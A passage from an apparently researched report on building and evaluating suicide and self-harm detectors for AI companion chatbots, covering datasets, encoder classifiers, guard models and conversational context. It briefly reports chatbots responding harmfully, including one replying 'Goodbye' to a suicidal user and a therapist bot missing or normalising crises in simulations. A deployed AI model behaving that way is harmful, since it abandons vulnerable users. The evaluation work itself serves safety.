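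Shing and colleagues rated the people in the dataset, not their individual posts, and told raters never to lower a rating because of a later post. If someone wrote "I'm going to kill myself" and later "I've decided not to kill myself", the person stayed at severe risk. This rule is cautious for judging a person, but it causes a problem when the ratings are reused for single posts. *A Quantitative and Qualitative Analysis of Suicide Ideation Detection using Deep Learning* (2022) gives each post its writer's rating, so the second message would become an example of severe risk. More than half of the posts are labeled severe risk this way. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) combines all of a user's posts into a single document, so the rating at least covers the text it was based on.

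The Columbia-scale Reddit dataset came a year after the Maryland one. *Knowledge-aware assessment of severity of suicide risk for early intervention* describes how four psychiatrists rated 500 Reddit users following the Columbia scale, with a pairwise agreement of 0.79. The scale's own categories were not enough for a forum where many people write to help others, because someone who describes getting over suicidal thoughts would count as having ideation. The team therefore added a "Supportive" category, and an "Indication" category for people who mention risk factors such as a divorce or a bereavement but don't want to hurt themselves.

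Gaur, Aribandi and colleagues (2021), in *Characterization of time-variant and time-invariant assessment of suicidality*, dropped the second addition, "Indication". They had the same psychiatrists rate individual posts, and removed the 52 users in this category because the raters disagreed too much about them. The professionals in Liao and colleagues' study were divided over the same border between risk and ordinary distress. Removing these users makes the labels more consistent, but a detector in a companion app would still have to classify people like them. Of the 448 users who remained, 122 were supportive, and models often failed to separate them from the rest. One model classified 20% of users with suicidal behaviour as supportive, and another classified 42% that way.

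Posts in newer datasets are rated individually, which suits a detector that reads single messages. Krishnan and colleagues had one psychiatrist rate all 516 of their posts and two others rate 20 of them. Weighted kappa was between 0.94 and 0.96, but it penalises disagreements between neighbouring levels only lightly, so it isn't comparable with the Maryland figures. It is also imprecise because it is based on only 20 posts, and Krishnan and colleagues claim only that other clinicians can follow the written definitions.

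### Private messages between young people

The Instagram messages in *Triaging Casual From Critical* (Qadir, Alsoubai and colleagues, 2026) are the most like companion chats of the datasets here. They came from an earlier project in which 195 people in the US aged 13 to 21 donated their private messages in return for a $50 gift card. Participants had to have at least two conversations that had made them or someone else feel unsafe, so they aren't typical of young Instagram users. Researchers read the 32,055 conversations and found self-harm or suicide language in 1,224 of them, or about 4%. They divided these 1,224 conversations into 2,019 segments, each on one topic.

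Each segment has one of three labels: "self" when someone discloses their own self-harm or suicidal thoughts, "other" when they discuss somebody else's, and "hyperbole" when they are joking or exaggerating, as in "This homework is killing me!" The raters' kappa of 0.76 measures agreement only on whether a conversation was relevant. Nobody measured agreement on the three labels, which are harder to judge. The study's text reports 1,262 "self" segments and 498 "hyperbole" segments, but a table has these numbers reversed. The pattern of errors fits the table, which would mean that "hyperbole" segments outnumbered "self" segments by more than two to one.

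Qadir and colleagues compared ten models, from methods based on word counts to BERT. DistilBERT, a smaller and faster version of BERT, was the best at separating self-harm messages from others, with 99% accuracy. When they removed the self-harm keywords, its accuracy fell to 88% and its precision fell from 99% to 80%. They describe this as holding up well, although the model made 12 times as many errors. A keyword list had guided the selection of self-harm messages, which probably made the original task easier.

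DistilBERT found the three labels harder. Qadir and colleagues tested it first on single messages and then on segments of 15 to 20 messages:

| Label | Precision, single message | Recall, single message | Precision, segment | Recall, segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self | 86% | 73% | 83% | 79% |
| Other | 86% | 78% | 90% | 95% |
| Hyperbole | 90% | 97% | 94% | 94% |

Overall accuracy rose from 89% to 91%. Context helped most with talk about other people and less with disclosures, and the model still missed about one in five disclosures. The most common and most dangerous mistake was classifying disclosures as exaggeration, which accounted for 39 of the 83 errors that Qadir and colleagues list.

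Even these results may overstate how well the model performs. At roughly 90% accuracy, 83 errors imply a test set of about 800 segments. That is a fifth of the 4,106 segments Qadir and colleagues had after adding reworded copies to their data, but about two fifths of the original 2,019. The test set therefore probably included reworded copies, perhaps of segments the model had trained on.

Context may be less helpful in conversations with companions, because the model used friends' reactions to interpret messages. It classified "And want to kill myself" as hyperbole when given only that message, but changed its classification when also given the friend's reply, "No don't kill yourself". In other cases, a friend's laughter showed that a message was harmless. Companions don't react like friends. One of the chatbots in Chu and colleagues' screenshots answered a suicidal user with "Goodbye",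 and a cautious chatbot may respond with concern to a joke about homework. Both kinds of reply could mislead a detector that learned to rely on friends' reactions.

### Labelling causes

None of these labels shows why someone is suicidal, which an operator might want to know before deciding how the chatbot should respond. Shimgekar and colleagues tried to label causes in their 59,607 posts, using the Interpersonal Theory of Suicide. According to this theory, suicidal behaviour is most likely when a person feels that they don't belong and are a burden to others, and has become less afraid of pain and death.

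A program assigned the labels. For each component of the theory, the team started with a list of phrases, such as "no social supports" for loneliness and "I hate myself" for self-hate. A small language model turned every post and phrase into 384 numbers, and a post got a label if its similarity to the phrases reached 0.60. The program then extracted new phrases from the labelled posts, psychologists on the team removed the unsuitable ones, and the process repeated until the list of phrases stopped changing.

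The first two causes each combine two components. The score for not belonging is the average of the scores for loneliness and lack of love, so a post with 0.70 for one and 0.52 for the other averages 0.61 and gets the label. The program labeled 13.7% of posts as showing not belonging, 5.8% as showing feeling like a burden and 3.3% as showing reduced fear of death. It gave all three labels to 2.5% of posts, and the study's term for this combination is "lethally suicidal".

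Shimgekar and colleagues report that their classifiers were 87% to 95% accurate and that experts agreed with 88% to 94% of the classifications they checked. The counts are still odd, because at least 82% of posts on a suicide forum have none of the three causes, yet 1,508 of the 1,980 posts with reduced fear of death also have both other causes, which are uncommon in the collection as a whole. The three scores probably all measure, in part, how much a post resembles suicide talk in general, though the causes may really occur together that often.

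Human readers find causes much more often. For the dataset in *Explainable Suicide Risk Assessment on Social Media with Multi-Task QLoRA* (2026), trained annotators marked 1,635 r/SuicideWatch posts for 24 factors related to suicide and found at least one in 92% of the posts. The two lists of causes differ, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. The hand-labeled posts come from only 153 people, and the rarest factor appears in just 8 posts, which is very little for a model to learn from.

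### What accuracy means

A model's accuracy measures its agreement with the labels, so it reflects actual risk only as well as the labels do. If scored against forum membership, a detector that flagged exactly the 159 Maryland users whom the specialists rated at moderate or severe risk would have a recall of only 65%, while one that merely recognised the style of r/SuicideWatch would have a recall of 100%.

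In *Reliable Self-Harm Risk Screening via Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Karnam and Joshi (2026) used language models to screen 250 Reddit posts. They labelled the 50 posts from r/SuicideWatch unsafe and the 200 from other mental health forums safe. Every version of the system that gave usable results missed the same five posts labelled unsafe, however many times it queried the model. Karnam and Joshi read the five and found that two explicitly denied suicidal intent and one came from a caregiver asking how to help someone. Without those three, recall would be 96% instead of 90%. The systems also flagged about 23% of the posts labelled safe. Some of those flags may have been correct, since people also write about suicidal thoughts on depression forums.

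They found similar errors in a set of hand-labelled chatbot replies. Some of the replies marked unsafe were appropriate refusals, so a system lost points for correctly classifying them as safe.

Poor training labels also make a model less accurate. Shing and colleagues trained a model on the online workers' ratings and tested it against the specialists' ratings, and its macro F1 was 0.46. The workers scored only 0.50 on the same test. A model can average out random mistakes in its training labels, but if the workers routinely overrate moderate risk, the model will learn to do the same.

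Expert labels can make a classifier more accurate, but errors in those labels still limit its accuracy. Krishnan and colleagues acknowledge that a higher score in their study means closer agreement with one psychiatrist, who rated the posts and also wrote the definitions and the best-performing prompt. Shing and colleagues had no health records or outcomes to check their specialists' ratings against, and the specialists could all have misjudged the same person in the same way.

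Labels can also come from the writers themselves, instead of from people who read their posts. *Bored to Death* (2024) uses 228,052 Facebook posts by 1,006 people who had also filled in a Columbia-scale questionnaire. Labels like these can identify a person at risk who never mentions suicide online, which no reader of the posts could do reliably. But they describe the person, so they can't show which messages a detector should have flagged.

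## How a fine-tuned encoder classifies a message

An encoder turns a message into a list of numbers, and fine-tuning teaches it which lists go with the label "self-harm". Most detectors of this kind start from BERT, which Google released in 2018. BERT learned a good deal about English by predicting hidden words in books and Wikipedia articles, so a team can fine-tune it with a few thousand labelled messages instead of millions.

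### From text to a score

A program called a tokenizer first splits the message into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list of about 30,000. "Wake" is a single token. If a word isn't on the list, as with much new slang, the tokenizer breaks it into shorter pieces that are on the list, so BERT, unlike VADER, doesn't skip unfamiliar words. One common version of BERT converts all text to lower case first, so "SUCKS" and "sucks" become the same input.

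Each token starts as a vector (a list) of 768 numbers that depends only on the token and its position. The vector for "killing" therefore starts out much the same in "my feet are killing me" as in "I think about killing myself". The next step, attention, adjusts it to the context. The model computes three new vectors for every token, called the query, the key and the value. It compares the query of one token, q, with the key of every token in the message, k, and turns the results into weights that add up to 1:

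weight of token j = exp(q · kⱼ / √d) / (the sum of the same expression over all tokens)

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in q and kⱼ and adding up the products, and d is the length of the key vector. Suppose q is the query for "killing" in "my feet are killing me", and q · kⱼ / √d is 0 for "my", 2 for "feet", 0 for "are", 1 for "killing" and 1 for "me". The weights are then 0.07, 0.50, 0.07, 0.18 and 0.18. The model mixes the value vectors in these proportions, so half of what it adds to the vector for "killing" comes from "feet". Real attention weights are rarely this easy to interpret. The standard BERT has 12 layers, and each layer does this 12 times in parallel with different queries, keys and values.

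BERT's attention runs in both directions, so each token's vector can draw on the words before and after it. The language models behind chatbots read only from left to right, because they are trained to predict the next word. When such a model processes "easier" in "it would be easier not to wake up", it hasn't reached the words that make "easier" alarming. The vector for its last token can still draw on the whole message, so reading in both directions helps a classifier but isn't necessary.

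BERT also puts a marker at the start of every text. The marker has no meaning of its own, and fine-tuning trains the model to collect in it whatever matters for the label. Its vector after the last layer is the summary vector, h. (Some models average the vectors of all the tokens instead.) The classifier multiplies each number in h by a learned weight, adds a constant b, and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1:

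z = w · h + b

p = σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the woman in the earlier example writes, "I don't know what any of this is for anymore." To keep the arithmetic short, let h have three numbers instead of 768: 0.8, −0.5 and 1.1. If the weights are 1.5, 0.6 and −1.0 and b is −1.0, then:

z = 1.2 − 0.3 − 1.1 − 1.0 = −1.2

p = 1 / (1 + e^1.2) = 0.23

The detector misses this message at a threshold of 0.5 and flags it at 0.2. The threshold is separate from the model, so changing it requires no retraining. A later section covers how to choose it.

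### Training on rare signals

At the start of fine-tuning, w and b are arbitrary. The training program scores a batch of labelled messages, measures how wrong the scores are, and nudges w, b and usually all of BERT's own numbers in the direction that reduces the error. The usual measure is cross-entropy. If y is 1 for a real signal and 0 for a harmless message,

loss = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

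The loss for the woman's message is −ln 0.23, or 1.46, if its label is 1, and −ln 0.77, or 0.26, if its label is 0. A confident mistake has a much larger loss, such as 4.6 for a real signal with a score of 0.01.

Harmless messages cause trouble by sheer number. Imagine a batch with one real signal and 20 harmless messages, all of which the model currently scores at −1.2. Each message pulls the model's scores up or down with a strength equal to the difference between p and its label. A common remedy is to multiply the loss of every real signal by a fixed weight, here 20:

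| Messages, all scored at −1.2 | Total loss | Total pull on the scores |
|---|---|---|
| One real signal, unweighted | 1.46 | 0.77 up |
| One real signal, weighted by 20 | 29.27 | 15.37 up |
| Twenty harmless messages | 5.27 | 4.63 down |

Without the weight, the model reduces its loss fastest by lowering all its scores, including the one for the real signal, whereas with the weight it does so by raising them. If the model can't tell the messages apart at all, it ends up giving each of them 0.05 without the weight and 0.5 with it.

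Weighting by 20 multiplies the odds that a well-fitted model assigns to every message by 20, which adds ln 20, or about 3, to z. The woman's message would move from −1.2 to 1.8, and p from 0.23 to 0.86. But a grumble about work that would have scored 0.08 would also rise, to about 0.62, and be flagged at a threshold of 0.5. Lowering the unweighted model's threshold from 0.5 to about 0.05 would have flagged nearly the same messages. The weight does help during training, because it puts more emphasis on features of the rare class. But the scores are no longer probabilities, and unless the developer corrects for the weight, someone who reads 0.86 as "86% likely" will greatly overestimate the probability.

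Copying the rare examples until they are as common as the others, which is called oversampling, has the same effect on the scores.

### Several labels, longer texts

One summary vector can serve several labels. The developer gives each label its own w and b, and adds up the losses during training. For "I cut again last night, I don't want to die though", a detector might return 0.93 for self-injury, 0.12 for suicidal ideation and 0.02 for concern about someone else. The scores need not add up to 1, since a message can have several labels or none. For levels that exclude each other, the developer uses a different final step, softmax, which makes the scores add up to 1. Each extra label takes almost no extra computation to run, since it adds only 769 numbers to BERT's 110 million, but it needs enough training examples of its own.

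BERT can take in at most 512 tokens, or nearly 400 words of English. That is enough for one chat message or a typical forum post, but an evening's conversation with an AI companion can run to several thousand tokens. If the program cuts off the end of a long conversation, it discards the newest messages, which matter most.

MentalBERT, a version of BERT released in 2021, doesn't remove this limit. It received further word-guessing training on Reddit posts about mental health, to learn how people write about depression or suicide before fine-tuning. Some of those posts came from r/SuicideWatch, so MentalBERT is best suited to the kind of text that already dominates the training data.

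ModernBERT, released in late 2024, accepts 8,192 tokens, or about 6,000 words. In BERT, every token attends to every other, so a text 16 times as long needs 256 times as many comparisons. ModernBERT avoids most of these comparisons by limiting tokens to attending to their neighbours in two out of three layers. A detector built on it can process the message about Saturday together with the one about not waking up, but whether it connects them depends on its training data.

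### A classifier for a German youth helpline

Another way round the limit is to encode each message separately and combine the results. *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Text Classifier for Suicidality Prediction* (Thomas, Lucht and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to chats from krisenchat, a German crisis text service for people up to 25. The study used 1,348 counselling sessions with people aged 14 and over, 1,011 for training and 337 for testing. Three raters practised using the Columbia scale on 50 other chats, rated the sessions independently and then settled their disagreements by discussion.

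The classifier estimates the probability of three labels for each session. "Suicidal ideation" covers the first two questions of the scale, "advanced suicidal engagement" covers everything from thinking about a method to an attempt, and "not suicidal" covers all other sessions. XLM-RoBERTa, an encoder trained on text in 100 languages, turns each message into a vector of 768 numbers. A recurrent network then processes these vectors in order, retaining information from earlier messages, and a final layer outputs the three probabilities.

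| Label | Precision | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not suicidal | 97% | 100% | 0.96 |
| Suicidal ideation | 71% | 65% | 0.85 |
| Advanced suicidal engagement | 69% | 72% | 0.87 |

The average AUROC was 0.89. A similar network that used the same vector for a word in every context reached 0.77 and recognised only 28% of the sessions with advanced engagement.

The classifier hardly ever mistook a suicidal session for a harmless one, but it assigned about three in ten suicidal sessions to the wrong one of the two levels.

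The near-perfect separation of harmless sessions is probably partly due to how the team chose them. They read the non-suicidal sessions and replaced any that mentioned suicidal thoughts or severe self-harm, and they left out sessions too short to judge. A detector in a companion app would also have to classify short and ambiguous conversations. The test was not fully independent either, because the team stopped training when accuracy on the test sessions stopped improving. Some printed figures can't be right, such as a 95% confidence interval for the ideation AUROC that runs from 0.97 down to 0.86.

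Thomas and colleagues are unusual in reporting calibration, which is whether the scores can be read as probabilities. If a model is well calibrated, about 70 of every 100 sessions that score 0.7 for a label have that label. One summary measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the score and the truth (1 or 0). It was 0.10 for the encoder and 0.18 for the word-vector model, while giving every label a score of one third would have produced 0.22. The encoder's scores for both suicidal labels were still too high below 0.5 and too low above it, and the team recommends recalibrating the model before any clinical use.

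Recalibrating on the same test set would not be enough, because the team had oversampled the rarer labels in both the training and test sessions, so that each label made up a third of the test. On this balanced test, a score of 0.7 for advanced engagement might correctly indicate a 70% probability. If only 1 in 100 real sessions involved advanced engagement, and nothing else changed, the same score would correspond to a probability of about 4.5%. The precision of 69% would fall for the same reason.

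The team used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a result among the players who produced it, to find out which words the classifier relies on. Suppose a model scores a message at 0.05 with two words removed, 0.50 with only "die" put back, 0.15 with only "plan" put back, and 0.80 with both. "Die" adds 0.45 if it is put back first and 0.65 if "plan" is already there, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.55. The value for "plan" is 0.20, and the two values add up to the full rise of 0.75. With more words, the method averages over many more combinations.

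The language that influenced the classifier's predictions of suicidal ideation included references to oneself, negations, low self-esteem, isolation and a focus on problems. For advanced engagement, it also included absolutist words and mentions of injuries and lethal methods. These lists fit earlier research on how suicidal people write, which is some evidence that the classifier learned more than krisenchat's routine phrases. But the lists are averages, and the same word can raise the score in one session and lower it in another. The published word-by-word examples use invented chats to protect privacy.

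In one of those invented chats, the classifier gave little weight to a misspelling of "Schluss gemacht", German for "broke up". Thomas and colleagues first interpret this as a sign that the classifier handles typing errors well, but later say that the encoder can't fully capture misspelled language. The second explanation seems at least as likely, because a model that fails to capture a word's meaning will also give it little weight.

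### High scores on Reddit, low scores elsewhere

The German study is unusual partly because few others use conversations. *Evaluating of BERT-based and Large Language Mod for Suicide Detection* (Levkovich and Omar, 2024) reviewed 29 studies published between 2020 and 2024, most of which tested BERT or a relative on posts from Reddit, Twitter and similar sites. Several reported accuracies of 95% or more, but Levkovich and Omar had serious concerns about the applicability of 22 of the 29, mainly because the text came from particular platforms, languages or groups of people.

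Even 22 may be too few for anyone building a detector for an AI companion. Deshpande and Warren's Reddit study is among those with low concern on every criterion, though nobody had tested its model on messages to a chatbot. (The review also lists the study as using 1.6 billion posts, but its largest dataset had 1.6 million tweets.) The review's table gives some indication of how models perform outside Reddit. In one study, BERT had a recall of 96% on Reddit posts and 85% on tweets. In another, using health records, a transformer reached an F1 of 0.96 for suicide attempts but only 0.52 for suicidal ideation.

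In *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails*, Zhang and Ren (2025) trained a self-harm detector at IBM, using a BERT encoder and posts from r/SuicideWatch and r/teenagers. It scored an F1 of 97% on held-out posts, but on 20,000 entries from the company's internal chatbot logs, which included both users' prompts and the model's replies, its precision was 30% and its recall 36%. These percentages imply that the logs contained 89 cases of self-harm and that the detector raised 106 flags, of which 32 were correct. (The paper reports an F1 of 16% on the logs, but this precision and recall give 33%.) These were also the easier entries, since Zhang and Ren kept only those on which all five annotators agreed.

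They suspected that posts written by people differ from text written by a language model, and that two forums cover far fewer topics than a chatbot does. To test the first idea, they had another model paraphrase the Reddit posts, and recall fell from 96% to 70%. They treat the paraphrases as equal in meaning, but one of the two printed examples omits the writer's statement that he feels alone, so lost content may explain some of the drop.

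To reduce the detector's false alarms, Zhang and Ren collected them from the logs, had people check them, and added them to the training data as a third class. The reported figures imply that the new detector flagged 101 log entries, 83 of them correctly, for a precision of 82% and a recall of 93%. This is encouraging because any operator with logs can use the same method. But Zhang and Ren don't say whether they kept the log entries used for training out of the 20,000 used for testing. If they didn't, part of the improvement comes from the detector memorizing those entries. The logs also came from general use inside a company, where people talk to a chatbot differently from how they talk to a companion.

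### Mila's guardrail reads the replies

Mila's Suicide Prevention Guardrail is a fine-tuned BERT model that classifies a chatbot's replies, not the user's messages. It flags replies that encourage suicide or self-harm or explain how to do either, and is meant for chatbots that young people use. Mila and ROOST, a nonprofit that develops free safety tools, released an early version in July 2026 (Mila, 2026). The guardrail doesn't detect whether a user is suicidal, so operators need a separate detector for self-harm signals in users' messages.

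BERT's main appeal is its small size. According to ROOST's *Mila's Suicide Prevention Guardrail*, the model runs on an ordinary processor, without the graphics chips that larger models need, and a developer can adjust the balance between missed cases and false alarms. Anyone can download the model and the prompts that Mila used to generate its training data.

On 1,200 synthetic examples that Mila had kept out of training, the guardrail's F1 was 0.99. On a smaller set of handcrafted cases with indirect or coded language, its recall was about 0.89, so it missed about one in nine. The recall figure is more useful because a model trained on synthetic text can learn patterns specific to the generator, and held-out examples from the same generator share those patterns. ROOST gives no precision for the handcrafted cases, so it isn't clear how many harmless replies the guardrail would flag at that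 setting. ROOST lists testing on real chatbot output as work still to do.

The guardrail also checks one reply at a time, so it would probably let through the "Goodbye" in Chu and colleagues' screenshots, because the word is harmless by itself. Mila plans versions that check longer conversations and users' messages.

### Encoders and guard models

Guard models, such as Llama Guard, are the main alternative to encoders and are usually much larger. Some write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, which is meant to make the verdict more accurate. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) tested whether it does, using 127,465 moderation examples with both labels and written reasoning. Na trained the same small Llama model twice, once to write the reasoning and then the label, and once to write only the label. Na also fine-tuned ModernBERT on the labels to create LeanGuard, which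 uses one summary vector and three sets of weights, one each for harmful requests, harmful replies and refusals.

| Model | Parameters | Writes reasoning | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 1.24 billion | Yes | 81.4 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1.24 billion | No | 81.4 |
| GuardReasoner-1B | 1.24 billion | Yes | 82.1 |
| GuardReasoner-3B | 3 billion | Yes | 82.5 |
| LeanGuard | 0.395 billion | No | 82.9 |

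GuardReasoner is an existing guard model trained on the same examples through a longer process. Reasoning made no difference to the Llama model, and the much smaller encoder, ModernBERT, matched or slightly beat everything else. Na concludes only that an encoder is good enough, not that encoders are inherently better, since ModernBERT is newer and was trained differently. The reasoning also seems to come after the decision, because when Na had the guard write its reasoning several times and took a majority vote, the verdict changed for only about 5% of the inputs.

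*Lightweight Safety Guardrails Using Fine-tuned BERT Embeddings* (2025) describes a 67-million-parameter encoder that performed about as well on one safety test as the 7-billion-parameter Llama Guard.

Na estimates that LeanGuard uses about 100 times less compute than the guard model, but this is probably too high. The estimate assumes that the guard model rereads the whole input each time it writes a token. In practice, language models store their intermediate results, so if a guard reads 500 tokens and writes 100, the saving in arithmetic may be closer to 4 times. The saving in time is larger, because the guard has to write its 100 tokens one after another while the encoder finishes in a single pass. For an app that wants to show a banner along with the chatbot's reply, the delay matters more than the arithmetic. A guard that writes only the label avoids most of this delay.

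LeanGuard's advantage is clearest when false alarms must be rare. At thresholds that flagged 1% of harmless texts, it caught 44.8% of harmful ones, still less than half, while the reasoning guard caught 10.1%. Reasoning guards tend to give scores close to 0 or 1, which leaves little room to rank one doubtful message above another. Rescaling the scores can't fix this because it doesn't change their order.

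It also performed almost as well when some training labels were wrong. When Na randomly corrupted 30% of the training labels, the average F1 fell from 83.0 to 80.6 in the run tested. Many errors in forum labels, however, are not random.

None of these tests focuses on self-harm. Most involve judging whether a request or reply is harmful, which is often clear from the text, but "Saturday, probably. My sister's away then" contains nothing harmful in itself. Na acknowledges that the tests may be too easy to show a benefit from reasoning, and expects reasoning to help with decisions that take several steps. Working out what will happen on Saturday takes several steps, so the result doesn't settle whether a companion's detector can do without reasoning.

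Large language models can detect crisis messages very well when given instructions for the task. In *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025) tested a filter from Verily, the health company where most of them work. The filter is a GPT-type model with detailed clinical instructions, and it looks for eight kinds of crisis, including suicide, self-harm, abuse and psychosis. On 1,800 simulated messages, it had a recall of 99% and a false positive rate of 0.8%. An NVIDIA guard model had a recall of 76% and a false positive rate of 24%, while OpenAI's moderation tool had a recall of 42% and a false positive rate of 0.1%.

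The comparison favors the filter because OpenAI's and NVIDIA's tools don't have categories for all eight kinds of crisis, so the 42% is not OpenAI's recall for self-harm. The messages were also mostly easy to classify, since about 91% of the crisis messages were explicit and the harmless ones dealt with matters such as appointments and insurance. On 794 messages from an NVIDIA dataset about suicide and self-harm, the filter's recall was still 98%, but its false positive rate rose to 14%. The other two tools had recall of around 90% and slightly lower false positive rates. Nelson and colleagues didn't test a fine-tuned encoder or report how long the filter takes, so their results can't show that the filter's extra size is justified.

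ROOST suggests that operators pair reasoning models with faster, cheaper classifiers, much as the two-stage detector in Ash does. The drawback is that a message the classifier misses never reaches the reasoning model.

### Using the chatbot's own numbers

A chatbot also turns each message into vectors to write its reply. If those vectors already separate self-harm from other talk, a detector could apply p = σ(w · h + b) to them without an encoder. This classifier is called a linear probe. In *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*, Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026) trained linear probes on four small language models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using the vector of the last token in each social media post.

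On 600 posts from a dataset with fairly clear-cut labels, the best probe for each model had an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.97. On 400 posts from X, where more of the language was figurative, the range was 0.70 to 0.82. The probes worked best in or next to the last layer. They tended to miss metaphors and pop culture references, and they raised false alarms over mental health campaigns, content warnings and descriptions of someone else's crisis.

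For the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, h has 3,072 numbers, so a probe needs about 3,000 multiplications per message, far fewer than generating a reply takes. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros didn't measure how much computation the probes need or test them on conversations, and the models behind commercial companions may be much larger than these. The direction that separates self-harm from other posts changes from layer to layer, so a probe trained on an early layer won't work on a late one. An operator would also have to train a new probe whenever it changed the model. And because a probe uses the chatbot's internal representation of a message, it is likely to fail on messages the chatbot misinterprets, which are the ones a separate detector is meant to catch.

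## Following risk across a conversation

The message "Saturday, probably. My sister's away then" is harmless if the chatbot has just asked a user when she could paint her hallway, but alarming if she has just written that it would be easier not to wake up. A classifier that reads only this message has to give it the same score in both cases, so one score will be wrong.

Context can also show that an alarming message is harmless. For *SuiChat-CN*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected messages from 20 public Chinese-language Telegram groups about suicide. In one example, someone writes about dying and suicide, and a friend's next message shows that the writer has just lost a game. In another, someone uses a slang word for drugs and talks of "leaving", among other messages about life having no meaning. Psychologists rated the first writer as low risk and the second as high risk. In 37.6%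 of the high-risk conversations, the risk showed only in indirect language like the second writer's.

Sometimes no single message stands out, even in context. A user might mention at turn 5 that they are sleeping badly, at turn 15 that friends have stopped calling, and at turn 30 that a neighbour has taken the cat. Each remark is ordinary, but together they are a reason to ask how the person is doing. This gradual movement towards distress is called drift.

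A detector can use context by processing earlier turns along with each new message, combining vectors for each message, keeping a running risk score, or analyzing the whole transcript afterwards.

### Reading the earlier turns

The simplest method is to put the earlier turns in front of the new message and classify all of it together. Wang and colleagues measured how much this helps by having language models grade stretches of group chat on six levels, once with the whole stretch (19 messages on average) and once with only the suspicious message. Of the 21 models they list, 18 had a lower macro F1 without the context, and the median change was a loss of about 3 points. The best model's score fell from 77.3 to 71.3. The other three models did better without the context, one by 5.4 points.

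These effects are small for something Wang and colleagues call essential, but the test probably understates the value of context. They found the suspicious messages by searching for 3,508 risk terms, so the one message left after the context was removed was usually the most telling. Such a search would have missed the message about Saturday. They also left out the 36% of machine-labelled conversations where their labelling models disagreed, and context may matter most in those.

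Earlier turns can also make a model less accurate. Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*, inserted 400 statements, some with suicidal ideation and some without, at different depths in therapy transcripts and synthetic ones. The surrounding text didn't help classify the statements, so the experiment measured only the effect of added length. Across 49 language models, F1 fell as the statements appeared later in the conversation, up to turn 200. Eight clinicians doing the same task had a mean F1 of 0.86 at both the start and turn 200, but eight of the nine proprietary models still outperformed them at turn 200.

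The content of the preceding text affected performance more than its length, and adversarial text lowered performance the most. Repeating the instructions recovered a median of 89% of the lost performance on therapy transcripts. This is a simple fix for an operator that uses a prompted language model as its detector.

Computation is another limit. A detector that rereads the whole conversation after each user message has read the first message 100 times by the hundredth. A guard model that reads from left to right can store and reuse its computations for earlier turns, but an encoder such as BERT can't, because each new word changes the vectors of all the words before it. Operators can save computation by keeping only a window of recent turns. But if the window holds 20 turns and the woman talks about a television series for 25, the detector reads the message about Saturday without the earlier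 message that makes it alarming.

### MindGuard

In *MindGuard*, Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues (2026) describe a detector of this kind that they built at the company Sword Health. It reads each user message together with the conversation so far and classifies the message as safe, self-harm or harm to others. Harm to others is a separate category because clinicians have different legal duties when a patient threatens someone else.

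MindGuard's safe category is deliberately broad and includes depression without suicidal thoughts, past trauma, and figures of speech such as "I'm drowning in work". In the training data, it also includes passive ideation if the person has strong protective factors, such as close family. The same person would answer yes to the first question on the Columbia scale. MindGuard is therefore meant to detect messages that call for immediate action, so its recall isn't comparable with that of a detector that counts every wish to be dead.

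The training data are synthetic, based on about 300 scenarios that clinical experts helped to write. One language model played the patient and afterwards labelled each of the patient's messages, while other models played the therapist. The team used the resulting 5,812 labelled messages to fine-tune two guard models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The labelling model was given the whole conversation, including its ending, which a detector in use never has. Labels made with hindsight can teach a detector to pick up early hints, but may also teach it to flag similar remarks in conversations where no risk develops.

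For the test, ten clinical psychologists role-played patients in 25-minute chats with a therapist chatbot, and three others labelled 1,134 user turns from 67 of these conversations. They marked 3.7% of the turns, or about 42, as unsafe. All three agreed on 94.4% of the turns, but Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.57 because so few turns were unsafe. They disagreed about roughly 64 turns, more than they marked as unsafe.

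| Detector | AUROC | False positive rate at 90% recall | False positive rate at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindGuard 8B | 0.982 | 3.1% | 5.4% |
| MindGuard 4B | 0.981 | 4.1% | 5.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.970 | 6.6% | 8.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 0.960 | 8.4% | 13.3% |

With only about 42 unsafe turns, 90% recall means catching 38 of them, and the false positive rate at that point depends heavily on how the detector scored the hardest four or five. At that recall, the larger MindGuard would raise about 34 false alarms on the safe turns and Llama Guard about 72. That difference is large enough to take seriously, but the gap between AUROCs of 0.982 and 0.970 could easily be due to chance. Only about 20 of the unsafe turns concerned self-harm, and the table combines them with threats to others. Precision would also be lower in ordinary companion chats, where real signals are much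 rarer.

Farinhas and colleagues then tested whether the detector makes a chatbot safer. A language model played a patient who began with a problem such as stress at work and brought up a crisis at a set turn. The team ran 145 such scripts five times each. GLM-4.6, a large language model playing the therapist, did not respond to the crisis in 25.1% of the conversations. This fell to 7.6% when the 4-billion-parameter MindGuard monitored the conversation and warned the chatbot after each flag. MindGuard reduced missed crises by 70%, compared with 44% for the best general-purpose guard model. With MindGuard, replies that normalised or encouraged the danger fell from 13.7% to 3.3%. Two other chatbots improved similarly.

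In these scripts, the crisis appears in a single turn and is stated explicitly. The test therefore shows that MindGuard can catch a clear signal late in a conversation, but gives little evidence of whether it can detect risk that builds gradually. More than half of the scripts are about harm to others. GLM-4.6 also labelled the training data and judged the results, so if it tends to miss some way of expressing risk, the test would probably miss it too.

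### Combining vectors

The krisenchat classifier avoids reprocessing earlier messages by encoding each message once and passing the stored vectors, in order, to a second network. *Hierarchical Dual-Head Model for Suicide Risk Assessment via MentalRoBERTa* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) adds the time between messages. Its model encodes five consecutive Reddit posts by one person and adds to each post's vector a second vector representing the number of days since the previous post. A three-layer transformer then compares the five posts and predicts the risk level of the sixth, which is not part of its input.

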